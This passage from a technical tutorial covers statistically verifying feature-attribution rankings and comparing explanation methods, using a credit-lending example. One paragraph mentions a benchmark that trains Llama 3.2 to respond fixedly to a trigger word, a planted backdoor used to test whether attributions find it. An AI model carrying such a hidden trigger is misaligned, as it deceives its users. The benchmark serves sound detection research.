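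Number the features so that $\hat\phi_1 > \hat\phi_2 > \dots$, and let $\sigma_j$ be the standard error of $\hat\phi_j$. For each rival $j$, the test asks how likely such a large lead would be if the two true attributions were equal, given that feature 1 came out on top:

$$p_{1j} = \frac{1-\Phi(z_{1j})}{1-\Phi\bigl((\eta_{1j}-\mu_{1j})/s_{1j}\bigr)}, \qquad z_{1j} = \frac{\hat\phi_1-\hat\phi_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_j^2}}.$$

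Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, $\mu_{1j}$ is the average of the two estimates weighted by $1/\sigma^2$, and $s_{1j} = \sigma_1^2/\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_j^2}$. The cut-off $\eta_{1j}$ is the value feature 1 had to exceed to rank first, the larger of $\mu_{1j}$ and the highest estimate among the other features. If no other feature exceeds $\mu_{1j}$, the denominator is 1/2. This doubles the ordinary one-sided p-value, which corrects for the selection.

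The test verifies the top-ranked feature at error rate $\alpha$ if every $p_{1j}$ is at most $\alpha$. It needs no correction for the number of comparisons, because every one of them must pass. If the top-ranked feature does not truly have the largest attribution, some other feature has one at least as large, and the comparison with that feature alone limits the error rate to $\alpha$.

Comparing the leader with only the runner-up is not enough when the standard errors differ. Suppose the leader has an estimate of 0.30 and the runner-up 0.26, both with a standard error of 0.01, while a third feature has 0.20 with a standard error of 0.08. The p-value is 0.005 against the runner-up but 0.21 against the third feature, so the third feature could easily have the largest true attribution. *Gaussian Rank Verification* (Goldwasser, Fithian and Hooker, 2025) derives the test and gives an example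 with five variables where checking only the runner-up gives a false result at least 34.4 percent of the time at a nominal 5 percent.

The test is simpler to run when the estimates are independent. *Powerful rank verification for multivariate Gaussian data with any covariance structure* (Sood, 2025) proves that it then passes exactly when the smallest $z_{1j}$ is large enough, which means at least 1.96 for $\alpha = 0.05$. In the lender's list, the smallest value for income is its lead over debt, $0.03/0.0141 = 2.12$, so income passes with a p-value of 0.034.

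### Ordered ranks and top-k sets

To verify an ordered list, the procedure tests income against the other five features, then debt against the four features below it, and so on until a test fails. Debt passes because it is 9.2 standard errors ahead of age. Age then fails because it is only 0.7 standard errors ahead of job tenure, so the procedure stops with two verified ranks. The chance that any verified rank is wrong is at most $\alpha$, again without a correction for the number of tests.

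For a top-k set, every feature in the set has to rank significantly above every feature outside it, but the order within the set doesn't matter. The top four pass here because the closest pair across the boundary, job tenure and savings, is 5.7 standard errors apart. The top three fail because the boundary falls between age and job tenure, which are too close to separate. The user has to choose $k$ before seeing the results, because trying every $k$ and reporting the one that passes raises the chance of a false result above the stated error rate.

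Both procedures can rank features by absolute value. To do this, Goldwasser and Hooker flip the sign of each negative estimate and keep its standard error unchanged. This works well for features clearly different from zero, but less well near the bottom of the list.

### Correlated errors

The estimates are independent if each feature has its own random samples. They are not independent in permutation sampling with shared orders or in KernelSHAP, where every coalition affects all the estimates. In the three-feature example with shared orders, the independence formula understates the standard error of the gap between features 1 and 2, so the test would rank one of these equal features above the other about 17 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

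Goldwasser and Hooker considered a version of their test that accounts for correlation, but it required an assumption about the true attributions that nobody can check. Sood's version avoids that assumption and works for any known covariance matrix. A simpler rule is to divide each gap between a feature inside the top-k set and one outside it by the standard error of that gap, including the covariance, and compare the smallest result with 1.96. This rule can miss orderings that the full test would verify. In one extreme example by Sood, the full test verified the top-ranked feature essentially every time, while the simpler rule did so less than 6 percent of the time.

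Someone who has averaged ten runs of an explainer can estimate the standard error of the gap between two features without the covariance matrix, by calculating the gap in each run and dividing the standard deviation of the ten gaps by $\sqrt{10}$. With so few runs, the usual 95% threshold of 1.96 standard errors is too lenient, and the $t$-distribution gives 2.26. The result applies only to the background rows used, unless each run draws new ones.

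Sood's result covers top-k sets, including the top feature alone ($k = 1$). To report the top three features in order when their errors are correlated, a cautious option is to test the top-one, top-two and top-three sets separately, each at a third of the error rate. The threshold is then 2.39.

### Testing while sampling

Adding samples and retesting until the ranking passes makes a false order more likely, because noise can look like a real gap in any of the tests. If two features are tied, five equally spaced tests at the 5 percent level give a false order about 14 percent of the time, and 20 tests about 25 percent. Goldwasser and Hooker propose two algorithms to deal with this.

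SPRT-SHAP collects KernelSHAP samples in batches and replaces the p-value with a likelihood ratio, following the sequential probability ratio test that Abraham Wald published in 1945. The ratio compares how well the data fit a true gap equal to the observed one and how well they fit no gap at all. A rank passes when the ratio against every lower-ranked feature reaches $(1-\beta)/\alpha$, where $\beta$ is the accepted rate of missed differences. For $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the threshold is 16. If no third feature affects the comparison, the ratio is

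$$T = \frac{e^{z^2/2}}{2\,\Phi(z)},$$

so passing requires $z \ge 2.63$ instead of 1.96. For a given gap, that takes 1.8 times as many samples.

SPRT-SHAP's guarantee is weaker than Wald's result implies, because that result assumes a fixed alternative to "no gap", and SPRT-SHAP updates the alternative to match the data at every test. If two features are tied and sampling has no limit, the ratio will eventually pass the threshold by chance. A threshold of 2.63 keeps the error at 5 percent for about 15 equally spaced tests, but the experiments allowed 50. Goldwasser and Hooker mention designs from clinical trials that fix the number of tests in advance. One such design uses a threshold of 2.41 for five planned tests, which requires less computation and is easier to justify.

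StableSHAP estimates each feature from its own samples. When two features fail the test, it discards their samples, estimates how many they need and draws new ones, but keeps the samples for all other features. Resampling this way makes little sense for KernelSHAP, where discarding the samples for one feature means discarding them for all. Estimating features separately also takes about twice as many evaluations of $v$ as using shared orders, because each marginal contribution requires two.

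New samples make each test valid on its own, but repeated attempts still raise the chance of reporting a false order. Two tied features have a 5 percent chance of being falsely ordered on the first attempt and a 9.75 percent chance over two attempts. It is safer to use a pilot run only to choose the sample size, then test once on new samples.

### How many samples two features need

If both features get the same number of samples, the number needed for each is

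$$n' = \left(\frac{z}{\text{gap}}\right)^2(\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2),$$

where $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ are now the standard deviations of single samples, not standard errors. With $\sigma = 0.1$ for both features and $z = 1.96$, a gap of 0.02 needs

$$n' = \left(\frac{1.96}{0.02}\right)^2 (0.01 + 0.01) \approx 193$$

samples per feature. A gap of 0.005 needs 3,074, because a quarter of the gap takes 16 times as many samples.

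These numbers are minimums. If the true gap is exactly 0.02, a run with 193 samples per feature passes about half the time, because the estimated gap is as likely to fall below 0.02 as above it. Goldwasser and Hooker suggest adding a buffer of, for example, 10 percent, but that raises the chance of passing only to about 54 percent. Replacing 1.96 with $1.96 + 1.28$ raises it to 90 percent and requires about 525 samples per feature.

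They also give a formula that divides the samples in proportion to the two variances, but leave the best division as an open problem. Their formula needs as many samples in total as an equal split. The classical solution is to divide the samples in proportion to the standard deviations, which lowers the total by 20 percent when one standard deviation is three times the other.

The formula also shows when a ranking isn't worth pursuing. In the five runs for the refused applicant with a 0.94 probability of bad credit risk, the median attributions of savings and checking account differed by 0.005, while each feature's attribution varied by about 0.04 between runs. If the true gap is 0.005, determining which of the two ranks higher would take more than 80 runs.

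### How many ranks pass in practice

Goldwasser and Hooker tested the procedures on neural networks trained on five datasets with 12 to 30 features. They took 30 predictions from each dataset, explained each one 50 times with both separate sampling and KernelSHAP, and recorded how often a verified ranking or top-five set was wrong. The table gives the highest error rate for any prediction.

| Nominal error rate | Highest observed error rate |
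|---|---|
| 5% | 4% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 20% | 12% |

The results held for KernelSHAP even though its errors are correlated. But runs that verified nothing counted as correct, so a low error rate doesn't mean that the test verified much. The experiment also took the most common ranking in the 50 runs as the true one, which could be wrong for nearly tied features. Exact values would have been a better reference where feasible, as with the census data, which have 12 features and so only 4,096 coalitions.

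One experiment used German credit data with 20 features and the SHAP software's default budget of 2,088 sampled coalitions. At the 5 percent level, the test could not verify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the predictions. The median prediction had one verified rank, or two at the 20 percent level, and the best case had six. For most of these applicants, a list of five ordered features would therefore have included ranks that the test could not verify.

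The two sampling algorithms also stayed within their nominal error rates, although StableSHAP reached exactly 10 and 20 percent in some tests at those levels. These rates cover only predictions for which the algorithm finished in at least 90 percent of runs, so they leave out many of the near-ties where false orders are most likely. StableSHAP made fewer ranking errors than a method that divided the same total number of samples equally among features. For one census prediction, marital status led by such a wide margin that it needed only the initial 100 samples, which left more for features that were harder to separate. SPRT-SHAP usually failed to verify an ordered top five within 50,000 samples, but it could verify the unordered top-five set on all five datasets.

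For LIME, Goldwasser and Hooker ran S-LIME with a stricter error rate at each selection step, and the observed error rate also stayed at or below the nominal level.

### Rank intervals and approximate sets

*Confident Feature Ranking* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2023) gives every feature a range of possible ranks instead of stopping at the first unclear rank. The method tests every pair of features and corrects for the number of tests. If $a$ features are significantly above a given feature and $b$ are significantly below it, its rank interval runs from $1 + a$ to $d - b$, where $d$ is the number of features. With probability at least $1 - \alpha$, all the intervals contain the true ranks, so the guarantee still holds for any part of the list that a reader picks out afterwards.

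In the lender's list, the test fails to separate only three pairs: income and debt, age and job tenure, and savings and loan length. Each of the six features therefore gets an interval of two ranks. The gap of 2.12 standard errors between income and debt was enough for the step-down test, but it is too small after correcting for 30 one-sided comparisons. Goldwasser and Hooker likewise found that their procedure tended to verify more of the top ranks on the German credit data. Tukey's test, an older method for comparing all pairs, also requires larger gaps. With 20 independent features, it needs a gap of 3.54 standard errors instead of 1.96, which takes more than three times as many samples. The extra samples are worthwhile only if the whole list matters.

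Rank intervals also handle ties at the edge of a top-k set by including all the tied features. The lender's top three becomes a set of four, because age and job tenure could each be third.

Bandit methods instead choose which feature to sample next based on the results so far. Goldwasser and Hooker criticize these methods for their loose bounds and because some guarantee only an approximate top-k set, in which every feature is within $\epsilon$ of belonging to the true one. But an $\epsilon$ of 0.02 would let the lender accept either age or job tenure in the top three and stop sampling, which is sensible if a difference of 0.02 doesn't matter. An exact guarantee could require a very large number of samples to separate the two features.

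### Global rankings

A global ranking usually orders features by their mean absolute attribution over $m$ explained rows:

$$\hat I_j = \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}|\hat\phi_j(x_i)|.$$

Even if every local attribution is exact, a different sample of rows gives different mean attributions. Explaining more rows reduces this variation, but a larger coalition budget doesn't.

Neuhof and Benjamini designed their rank intervals for this case. For each pair of features, they calculate the difference in absolute attribution on every row and apply a paired $t$-test. The pairing accounts for the correlation between attributions computed on the same rows. They used TreeSHAP to explain a boosted-tree model of bike rentals and drew 1,000 samples of 50 rows each. The most common ranking appeared in 69.4 percent of samples, and another, with month and working day swapped, appeared in 29.1 percent. With 1,000 rows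 instead of 50, the rank intervals were much narrower.

The method is conservative, and in most simulations its intervals covered all the true ranks almost 100 percent of the time, although the target was 90 percent. Coverage can fail if a few rows have extremely large attributions. Features that the model doesn't use widen the intervals. In one dataset, 31 of the 118 features had zero importance, so each of them could occupy any of the bottom 31 places. Removing such features before testing gives the remaining comparisons more statistical power.

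The sensitivity tests in *φ-Table* gave more reassuring results, but they may overstate the agreement between rankings. They compared global SHAP rankings of random-forest models based on 50, 100 or 300 rows with a reference based on up to 600. Even with 50 rows, the top five features overlapped with the reference by 92 to 100 percent on average, and the rank correlations were at least 0.96. However, two of the seven datasets had at most five usable features, so their overlap had to be 100 percent. The smaller samples may also have shared rows with the reference, which would increase the agreement.

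The lowest overlap, 92 percent for air-quality data, means the top-five set contained 0.4 wrong features on average. On bike-rental data, the overlap was 97 percent and the rank correlation was 0.99. These high scores are compatible with the unstable order that Neuhof and Benjamini found on similar data, because swapping two neighbouring features barely changes either score. Fifty rows may be enough to find the important features, but not to rank them.

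Averaging over more rows doesn't remove the effect of noise in the local attributions, because taking absolute values stops positive and negative errors from cancelling, as in absolute SmoothGrad maps. A feature with a true attribution of zero and a standard error of 0.02 on every row would rank above one with a precisely estimated attribution of 0.010, and with enough rows a paired test would find the wrong order statistically significant. Local estimates therefore need to be accurate before a test on the global ranking can be trusted.

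A verified global rank also depends on how importance is defined. For a neural network on the air-quality data, the top five features under five other Shapley-based measures overlapped with SHAP's top five by only 52 to 80 percent on average.

### How to print the list

Suppose the lender always shows applicants four factors, so it chose $k = 4$ before seeing the estimates. It can then combine the two verified ranks with the verified top-four set:

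| Rank | Feature | Attribution | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income | 0.31 | 0.29 to 0.33 |
| 2 | Debt | 0.28 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| 3–4 | Age | 0.15 | 0.13 to 0.17 |
| 3–4 | Job tenure | 0.14 | 0.12 to 0.16 |
| 5–6 | Loan length | 0.05 | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| 5–6 | Savings | 0.06 | 0.04 to 0.08 |

Listing the features in each group alphabetically avoids suggesting a ranking that the test didn't support. A note should explain that a shared rank means the order is unresolved, not that the features are equally important. The ordered ranks and the top-four set each have an error rate of at most 5 percent, so the chance that at least one of them is wrong is at most 10 percent.

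The intervals for income and debt overlap even though their order passed the test. Each interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, so two intervals overlap until the gap between their estimates reaches 0.039, but a gap of 0.028 is enough to verify the order. Readers who judge ranks by whether the intervals overlap will miss some real differences, so the ranks need their own column.

It also helps to state how large a verified gap is. Sood's method gives a lower confidence bound, which in this simple case is found by subtracting 1.96 times its standard error from each gap and taking the smallest result. The top four features exceed the other two by at least 0.052, but income's lead over the rest may be as small as 0.002. Income's first place is statistically verified, but the lender would have little reason to treat income as more important than debt.

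P-values printed beside a ranking can mislead if they don't test the order of the features. In an example from *φ-Table* on the energy efficiency of buildings, roof area, overall height and surface area have SHAP importances of 0.266, 0.255 and 0.253, all with p-values of 0.001 or less. Those p-values test whether each feature's coefficient in a linear surrogate differs from zero, so they are not evidence that roof area ranks first.

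## Compare different explanation methods

KernelSHAP and permutation sampling both estimate Shapley values, so we can rank them by their distance from the exact values. We can't compare SHAP with LIME or integrated gradients this way, because these methods target different quantities. For the three-feature model $x_1x_2 + x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$ with a zero baseline, the Shapley values are $(0.5, 0.5, 1)$ and the plain gradient is $(1, 1, 1)$, and more model evaluations would not reduce this difference.

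Sarpong and Commey trace such differences to five choices: the value function, the reference point, the path, the distribution of altered inputs and, for methods that pass a score backwards through a network, the rule for dividing that score. They argue that asking which attribution is correct usually makes little sense. We can still ask which method works better for a given purpose, such as predicting what happens when a feature changes. A common score is useful only if it measures success at that purpose.

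### How much the methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs instead.

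Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. Suppose one method ranks the features behind a loan refusal as income (−), debt (+), age (+) and job tenure (+), while another ranks them as income (+), age (+), debt (+) and job tenure (+). With $k = 3$, the measures are:

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top $k$ that both lists contain | 3/3 |
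| Rank agreement | share in both lists at the same rank | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | share in both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | share with the same rank and sign | 0/3 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation over chosen features (here all four) | 0.8 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of feature pairs in the same order | 5/6 |

The comparison covered LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and gradient times input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. The sampling methods ran to convergence or used far more samples than earlier work recommended, so sampling noise is probably not the main cause of the disagreement between the methods.

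In one test, Krishna and colleagues compared explanations of a neural network trained on seven features of criminal defendants. Ten of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Feature agreement looked better, but it's a weak test here because they compared the top five of only seven features. Two such lists must share at least three features, and random lists share 71 percent of their features on average. Random lists have an average rank agreement of 14 percent, so these measures are hard to interpret without the value expected by chance.

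Plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed closely with gradient times input, but the two groups disagreed with each other because they are defined differently. For the linear model $2x_1 + x_2$ at $(1, 5)$, plain gradients and SmoothGrad give $(2, 1)$, the effect of a one-unit change in each feature. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline give $(2, 5)$, because they multiply that effect by the feature's distance from zero. The methods disagree here even though none of them makes an error. Krishna and colleagues suggest that methods disagree more on complex models because each makes different errors, which may be part of the reason.

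The methods disagreed more on text. For a classifier of news articles, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, although chance would give about 0.02. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP shared 95 percent of their top regions, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 over individual pixels.

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it. In 86 percent of responses, they relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

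Choosing the explanation that most methods agree on isn't reliable. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) explained a small classifier that predicts the sentiment of film reviews from 116 internal features of the language model GPT-2 Small. SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with each other. They then increased each feature inside GPT-2 and measured the shift in the model's preference between the words "wonderful" and "awful". The sizes of the attributions correlated with the sizes of these shifts at only 0.20 to 0.28, and the signs of the attributions had no clear relation to the direction of the shifts. Some of this mismatch may reflect a difference between the two models, because the attributions explained the classifier while the shifts were measured in GPT-2.

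### Five scores for faithfulness

An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the model does. Most faithfulness scores come from changing part of the input and comparing the model's response with the attribution. Let $S_k$ be the $k$ features with the highest attributions. Write $x^{\setminus S}$ for the input with the features in $S$ replaced by baseline values, and $x^{S}$ for the input with only those features kept. The common scores are:

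| Score | Formula | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | $\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d} f(x^{\setminus S_k})$ | low |
| Insertion | $\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d} f(x^{S_k})$ | high |
| Comprehensiveness | $f(x) - f(x^{\setminus R})$ | high |
| Sufficiency | $f(x) - f(x^{R})$ | low |
| Infidelity | $\mathbb E_I\bigl[(\phi^\top I - [f(x) - f(x - I)])^2\bigr]$ | low |

Here $f$ is the model's output for the class under explanation, $R$ is a short list of features, usually the top $k$, and $I$ is a random change to the input. Deletion and insertion are the areas under two curves. The deletion curve should fall quickly as the most important features are removed, and the insertion curve should rise quickly as they are added back.

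Papers don't always define the deletion curve the same way. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, remove the least important features first. If the insertion and deletion curves use the same baseline, their deletion area is one minus the insertion area, so it adds no information.

Deletion and insertion scores depend only on the order of the features, but infidelity also depends on the attribution values. In its formula, $\phi$ is an effect per unit of change. Suppose a feature with a weight of 2 in a linear model drops from 3 to 0. Multiplying the drop of 3 by the gradient of 2 gives the correct fall of 6 in the output. Multiplying it by the Shapley value of 6 gives 18, so we need to divide the Shapley value by 3 first.

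The choice of random changes also affects which attribution has the lowest infidelity. For the three-feature model, we can compare the gradient with the Shapley values:

| Change to the input | Gradient $(1,1,1)$ | Shapley values $(0.5,0.5,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one random feature | 0 | 0.17 |
| Remove a random non-empty set of features | 0.29 | 0.14 |

The gradient correctly predicts the effect of removing any one feature from this input. It is less accurate when several are removed together, because it counts the product $x_1x_2$ twice.

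### A new baseline can reverse the ranking

Deletion scores require a baseline value for each deleted feature. The linear model $2x_1 + x_2$ from the earlier example outputs 7 at $(1, 5)$. Integrated gradients gives the attribution $(2, 5)$, which ranks feature 2 first, while the gradient $(2, 1)$ ranks feature 1 first. Suppose the two features average 0 and 4 in the training data.

| Baseline | Outputs, feature 2 first | Deletion | Outputs, feature 1 first | Deletion |
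|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, $(0, 0)$ | 2, then 0 | 1 | 5, then 0 | 2.5 |
| Average, $(0, 4)$ | 6, then 4 | 5 | 5, then 4 | 4.5 |

A lower score is better, so integrated gradients score best with the zero baseline and the plain gradient scores best with the average one. Integrated gradients would also rank feature 1 first if they were computed with the average baseline. In this example, the score mainly depends on whether the explanation and the test use the same baseline.

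*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for linear models in general. With a zero baseline, gradient times input and integrated gradients have the best possible deletion score. If the test instead adds random noise of the same size to each feature, plain gradients and SmoothGrad are best.

They also compared more than 15 methods on over 2,000 images with the image classifier ResNet50. The baselines included noise, single colours, local averages and shuffled pixels. The deletion ranking changed considerably with the baseline, so a developer could pick a baseline that favours a particular method.

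The insertion ranking was much more stable across 11 baselines, but this is only limited evidence that it is reliable. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of baseline values, which is unlike the network's training images. About 80 percent of the insertion score came from images far outside the normal range, whereas 80 percent of the deletion score came from more normal ones. A method may therefore score well on insertion because it quickly makes the image look normal again, even if it hasn't identified what drove the original prediction.

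Baselines that removed more information also produced stranger images, and none did well on both counts. The network also confidently recognised a class in most images made only of baseline values. Picard and colleagues propose a baseline image that brings activations in the network's second-to-last layer close to zero. It improved the trade-off between removing information and avoiding strange images in their tests, but it depends on the model, so scores for two models would be computed with different baselines.

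### Different scores can pick different winners

Even with a fixed baseline, different scores can favour different explanations. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, construct a model with four features and an output of 20 when all are present. Removing one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1. The output is 1 with only features 1 and 2, 7 with features 2 and 3, 6 with features 3 and 4, and 5 with features 1 and 4. They score three attributions, using the top two features for sufficiency and comprehensiveness:

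| Attribution | Top two | Infidelity (low) | Sufficiency (low) | Comprehensiveness (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution does best on one score. The first exactly matches the effects of removing single features, but its top two features alone produce almost none of the output. The example has no sampling noise, and adding a feature never lowers the output, so neither noise nor odd model behaviour explains why the ranking reverses between scores.

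Shanklin and colleagues argue that the scores test different claims. A list of features could mean that the prediction depends on them, or that they are enough to produce it. An attribution could also be a forecast of what happens when the input changes. Calling an explanation "faithful" means that its claim is accurate, but doesn't specify what the claim is. More precise measurement can't determine which claim is meant, so the score has to be chosen based on how the explanation will be used.

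Earlier evidence also suggests that these scores are not interchangeable. Tomsett and colleagues, cited by Shanklin and colleagues, applied reliability tests from psychometrics to scores for image explanations and found that the scores did not measure the same notion of fidelity.

Pereira and colleagues provide more recent figures for tabular data. They explained logistic regressions, random forests and boosted trees on 32 datasets, using LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its mean and records the change in output. They used two faithfulness scores: Faithfulness Estimate, which measures how closely the attributions match the effects of changing features, and Selectivity, which is similar to deletion. The table gives the range of average scores over ten groups of models, sorted by predictive performance, for cases that all the models classified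 correctly.

| Method | Faithfulness Estimate (high is better) | Selectivity (low is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.81 to 0.94 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.29 to 0.63 |
| LIME | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.30 to 0.63 |

KernelSHAP beat LIME on Faithfulness Estimate in all ten groups, but LIME was ahead on Selectivity in eight of the ten. The Selectivity differences were too small to conclude that LIME is better. The large gaps on Faithfulness Estimate are not a general measure of quality either. As Pereira and colleagues note, feature ablation and Faithfulness Estimate use much the same procedure, which probably inflates feature ablation's score.

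Some of the gap may be sampling noise that more samples would remove, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. LIME and KernelSHAP each used 200 samples per explanation, although the datasets had 93 features on average and one had 1,776. LIME also used a kernel width of only 0.1, which can leave very few samples with non-negligible weight.

The same circularity can arise by design. Møller and colleagues trained an explainer to maximise the insertion area, so a high insertion score shows that the training worked but is weak evidence that the method is better for other purposes. They therefore also tested it with other scores, and it performed well.

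### Benchmarks with known answers

Another approach is to build a model whose workings are known and check whether the attributions match them. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) do this in *XAI-Units* with small neural networks whose weights they set by hand. Each network tests one kind of behaviour, as a unit test checks one part of a program. The table gives the mean squared error between the computed and expected attributions for four of these tests.

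| Method | Weighted sum | One feature cancels another | Weight depends on a category | Logical AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 0.175 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0.175 | 0 | 0.094 |
| LIME, linear surrogate | 0 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.064 |
| KernelSHAP | 0 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.355 |
| Shapley sampling | 0 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.010 |

All these methods handle the weighted sum, but none is best on every test. Gradient times input fails when a value of zero carries information, such as a heart rate of zero, because multiplying by zero gives an attribution of zero. Its error on that test was 11.9, while the other four methods in the table had no error.

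KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling estimate the same Shapley values when they use the same baseline, so the large gaps between them must come from sampling error or differences in the software. A reader could easily mistake these gaps for evidence about what the methods can explain.

Even the "known" answers depend on a convention. Lee and colleagues derived them by replacing inputs with a baseline, usually zero. The model's formula is known exactly, but it doesn't determine how to divide the credit for an interaction, so an exact Shapley value could count as an error if the benchmark divides that credit differently.

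Many synthetic benchmarks train a model on data generated from a known rule, but the model may not learn that rule. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem with their hand-built networks and include trained versions for comparison. But hand-built networks may behave differently from ordinary ones. When one feature cancelled another, for instance, integrated gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-built network and 0.060 on the trained one.

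For text, the test used a version of the language model Llama 3.2 trained to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appears. A good method should assign most of the attribution to that word. Feature ablation scored a perfect 1.00, compared with 0.67 for Shapley sampling, 0.37 for LIME, 0.14 for KernelSHAP and 0.04 for integrated gradients. Feature ablation removes one word at a time, which suits this test particularly well because a single word determines the response. On a version of the model that responded less reliably to the trigger, no method scored above 0.08.

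Tests with known answers are especially good at exposing software errors. The Captum library's implementation of DeepLIFT, a method that compares a network's activations with those for a reference input, had an error of 62.9 on one test. Lee and colleagues found that Captum applied a normalisation step to the wrong layer, and correcting this reduced the error to zero.

*OpenXAI* (2022), one of the two most popular toolkits, provides datasets, explanation methods, scores and public leaderboards. It mostly tests models trained on real data, for which no correct attribution is known. One of its scores measures how much the prediction changes when the top features are perturbed, and another does the same for the remaining features.

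Quantus offers more than 30 scores for the user's own models and explanations, but it includes no datasets. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) lists the six groups of scores in Quantus: faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity, randomisation and axiomatic properties. Only faithfulness directly concerns whether an attribution matches the model's response to changed inputs. Averaging over all six groups would mix faithfulness with other properties, such as how few features an explanation uses.

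### What complete and linear attributions cannot reveal

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed slightly. For example, a refused applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of methods can't reliably answer such questions, even with unlimited computation.

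The result covers methods that are complete, meaning that their attributions sum to the change in output from the baseline, and linear. Linear here means that the method treats each feature separately whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

With a single feature, completeness alone is enough to see the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 1, and compare two models:

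$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = \min(3x,\; 2 - x).$$

Both functions return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method gives the feature an attribution of 1. But raising the feature to 1.1 increases $f$ to 1.1 and lowers $g$ to 0.9. The attribution correctly describes the difference from the baseline in both cases, but it doesn't show whether increasing the feature further would raise or lower the output.

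The theorem extends this to many features. Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide between two possible behaviours near the input, such as "increasing" and "decreasing". Let the specificity be the probability of correctly recognising the first behaviour and the sensitivity the probability of correctly recognising the second, each for the least favourable model. Then

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1,$$

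which is no better than tossing a coin.

The proof requires continuous features and a baseline that puts some weight outside the neighbourhood of interest. The set of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any chosen behaviour near the input with suitable linear pieces elsewhere. Moderately large neural networks meet this condition, but linear models don't, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly. The theorem also doesn't cover the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't a complete attribution method. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can detect whether the output responds to sufficiently small changes.

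The theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't show that attributions fail for typical trained models, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested ten neural networks on each of eight tabular and image datasets. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and checked whether its attribution predicted the direction in which the model's output changed, or whether the feature had an unusually strong effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on both tasks. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

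The test of direction used only the attribution, not whether the feature was above or below the baseline. This makes the test harder than necessary for nearly linear models. If a feature has a weight of −1 and is one unit below average, its attribution is +1, although raising the feature would lower the output. Someone who knew that the value was below average could work out the correct direction. But many users take a positive attribution to mean that raising the feature will raise the output, and the experiment shows how unreliable that inference is.

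Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on the changed inputs instead. For example, we can test directly whether a higher income would help by keeping the applicant's other features fixed and comparing the predictions at 20 incomes, which takes 20 model calls. Testing combined changes to several features takes many more model calls, since 20 values for each of four features give 160,000 combinations. We also need to define the question clearly, including which changes are realistic.

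Caraker and colleagues prove a separate impossibility result about ranking correlated features when equally good models use them differently. Bilodeau and colleagues' result applies even to a single fixed model with independent features.

### A procedure for comparing methods

A comparison of explanation methods should start from a specific use, because "explain the model" is too vague to determine a score. The intended use should specify which changes matter, what the reader will see and what decision depends on the explanation. It's best to choose the score and baseline before seeing any results, because otherwise it's easy to find a combination that favours a preferred method.

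| Use | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Tell someone whether changing a feature would help | Run the model with that feature changed |
| Show a short list that is enough to support the prediction | Sufficiency, with the same list length |
| Find features that the prediction depends on | Comprehensiveness or deletion |
| Forecast the effects of many possible changes | Infidelity, with those changes as $I$ |
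| Check whether a method can find a known flaw | A model with that flaw planted in it |

Credit decisions show why the use needs to be this specific. American lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure by researchers at Wells Fargo that compares the applicant with an approved profile and lists the factors with the largest Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The first two factors have Shapley values of 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and enquiries. But correcting either the short history or the high credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors.

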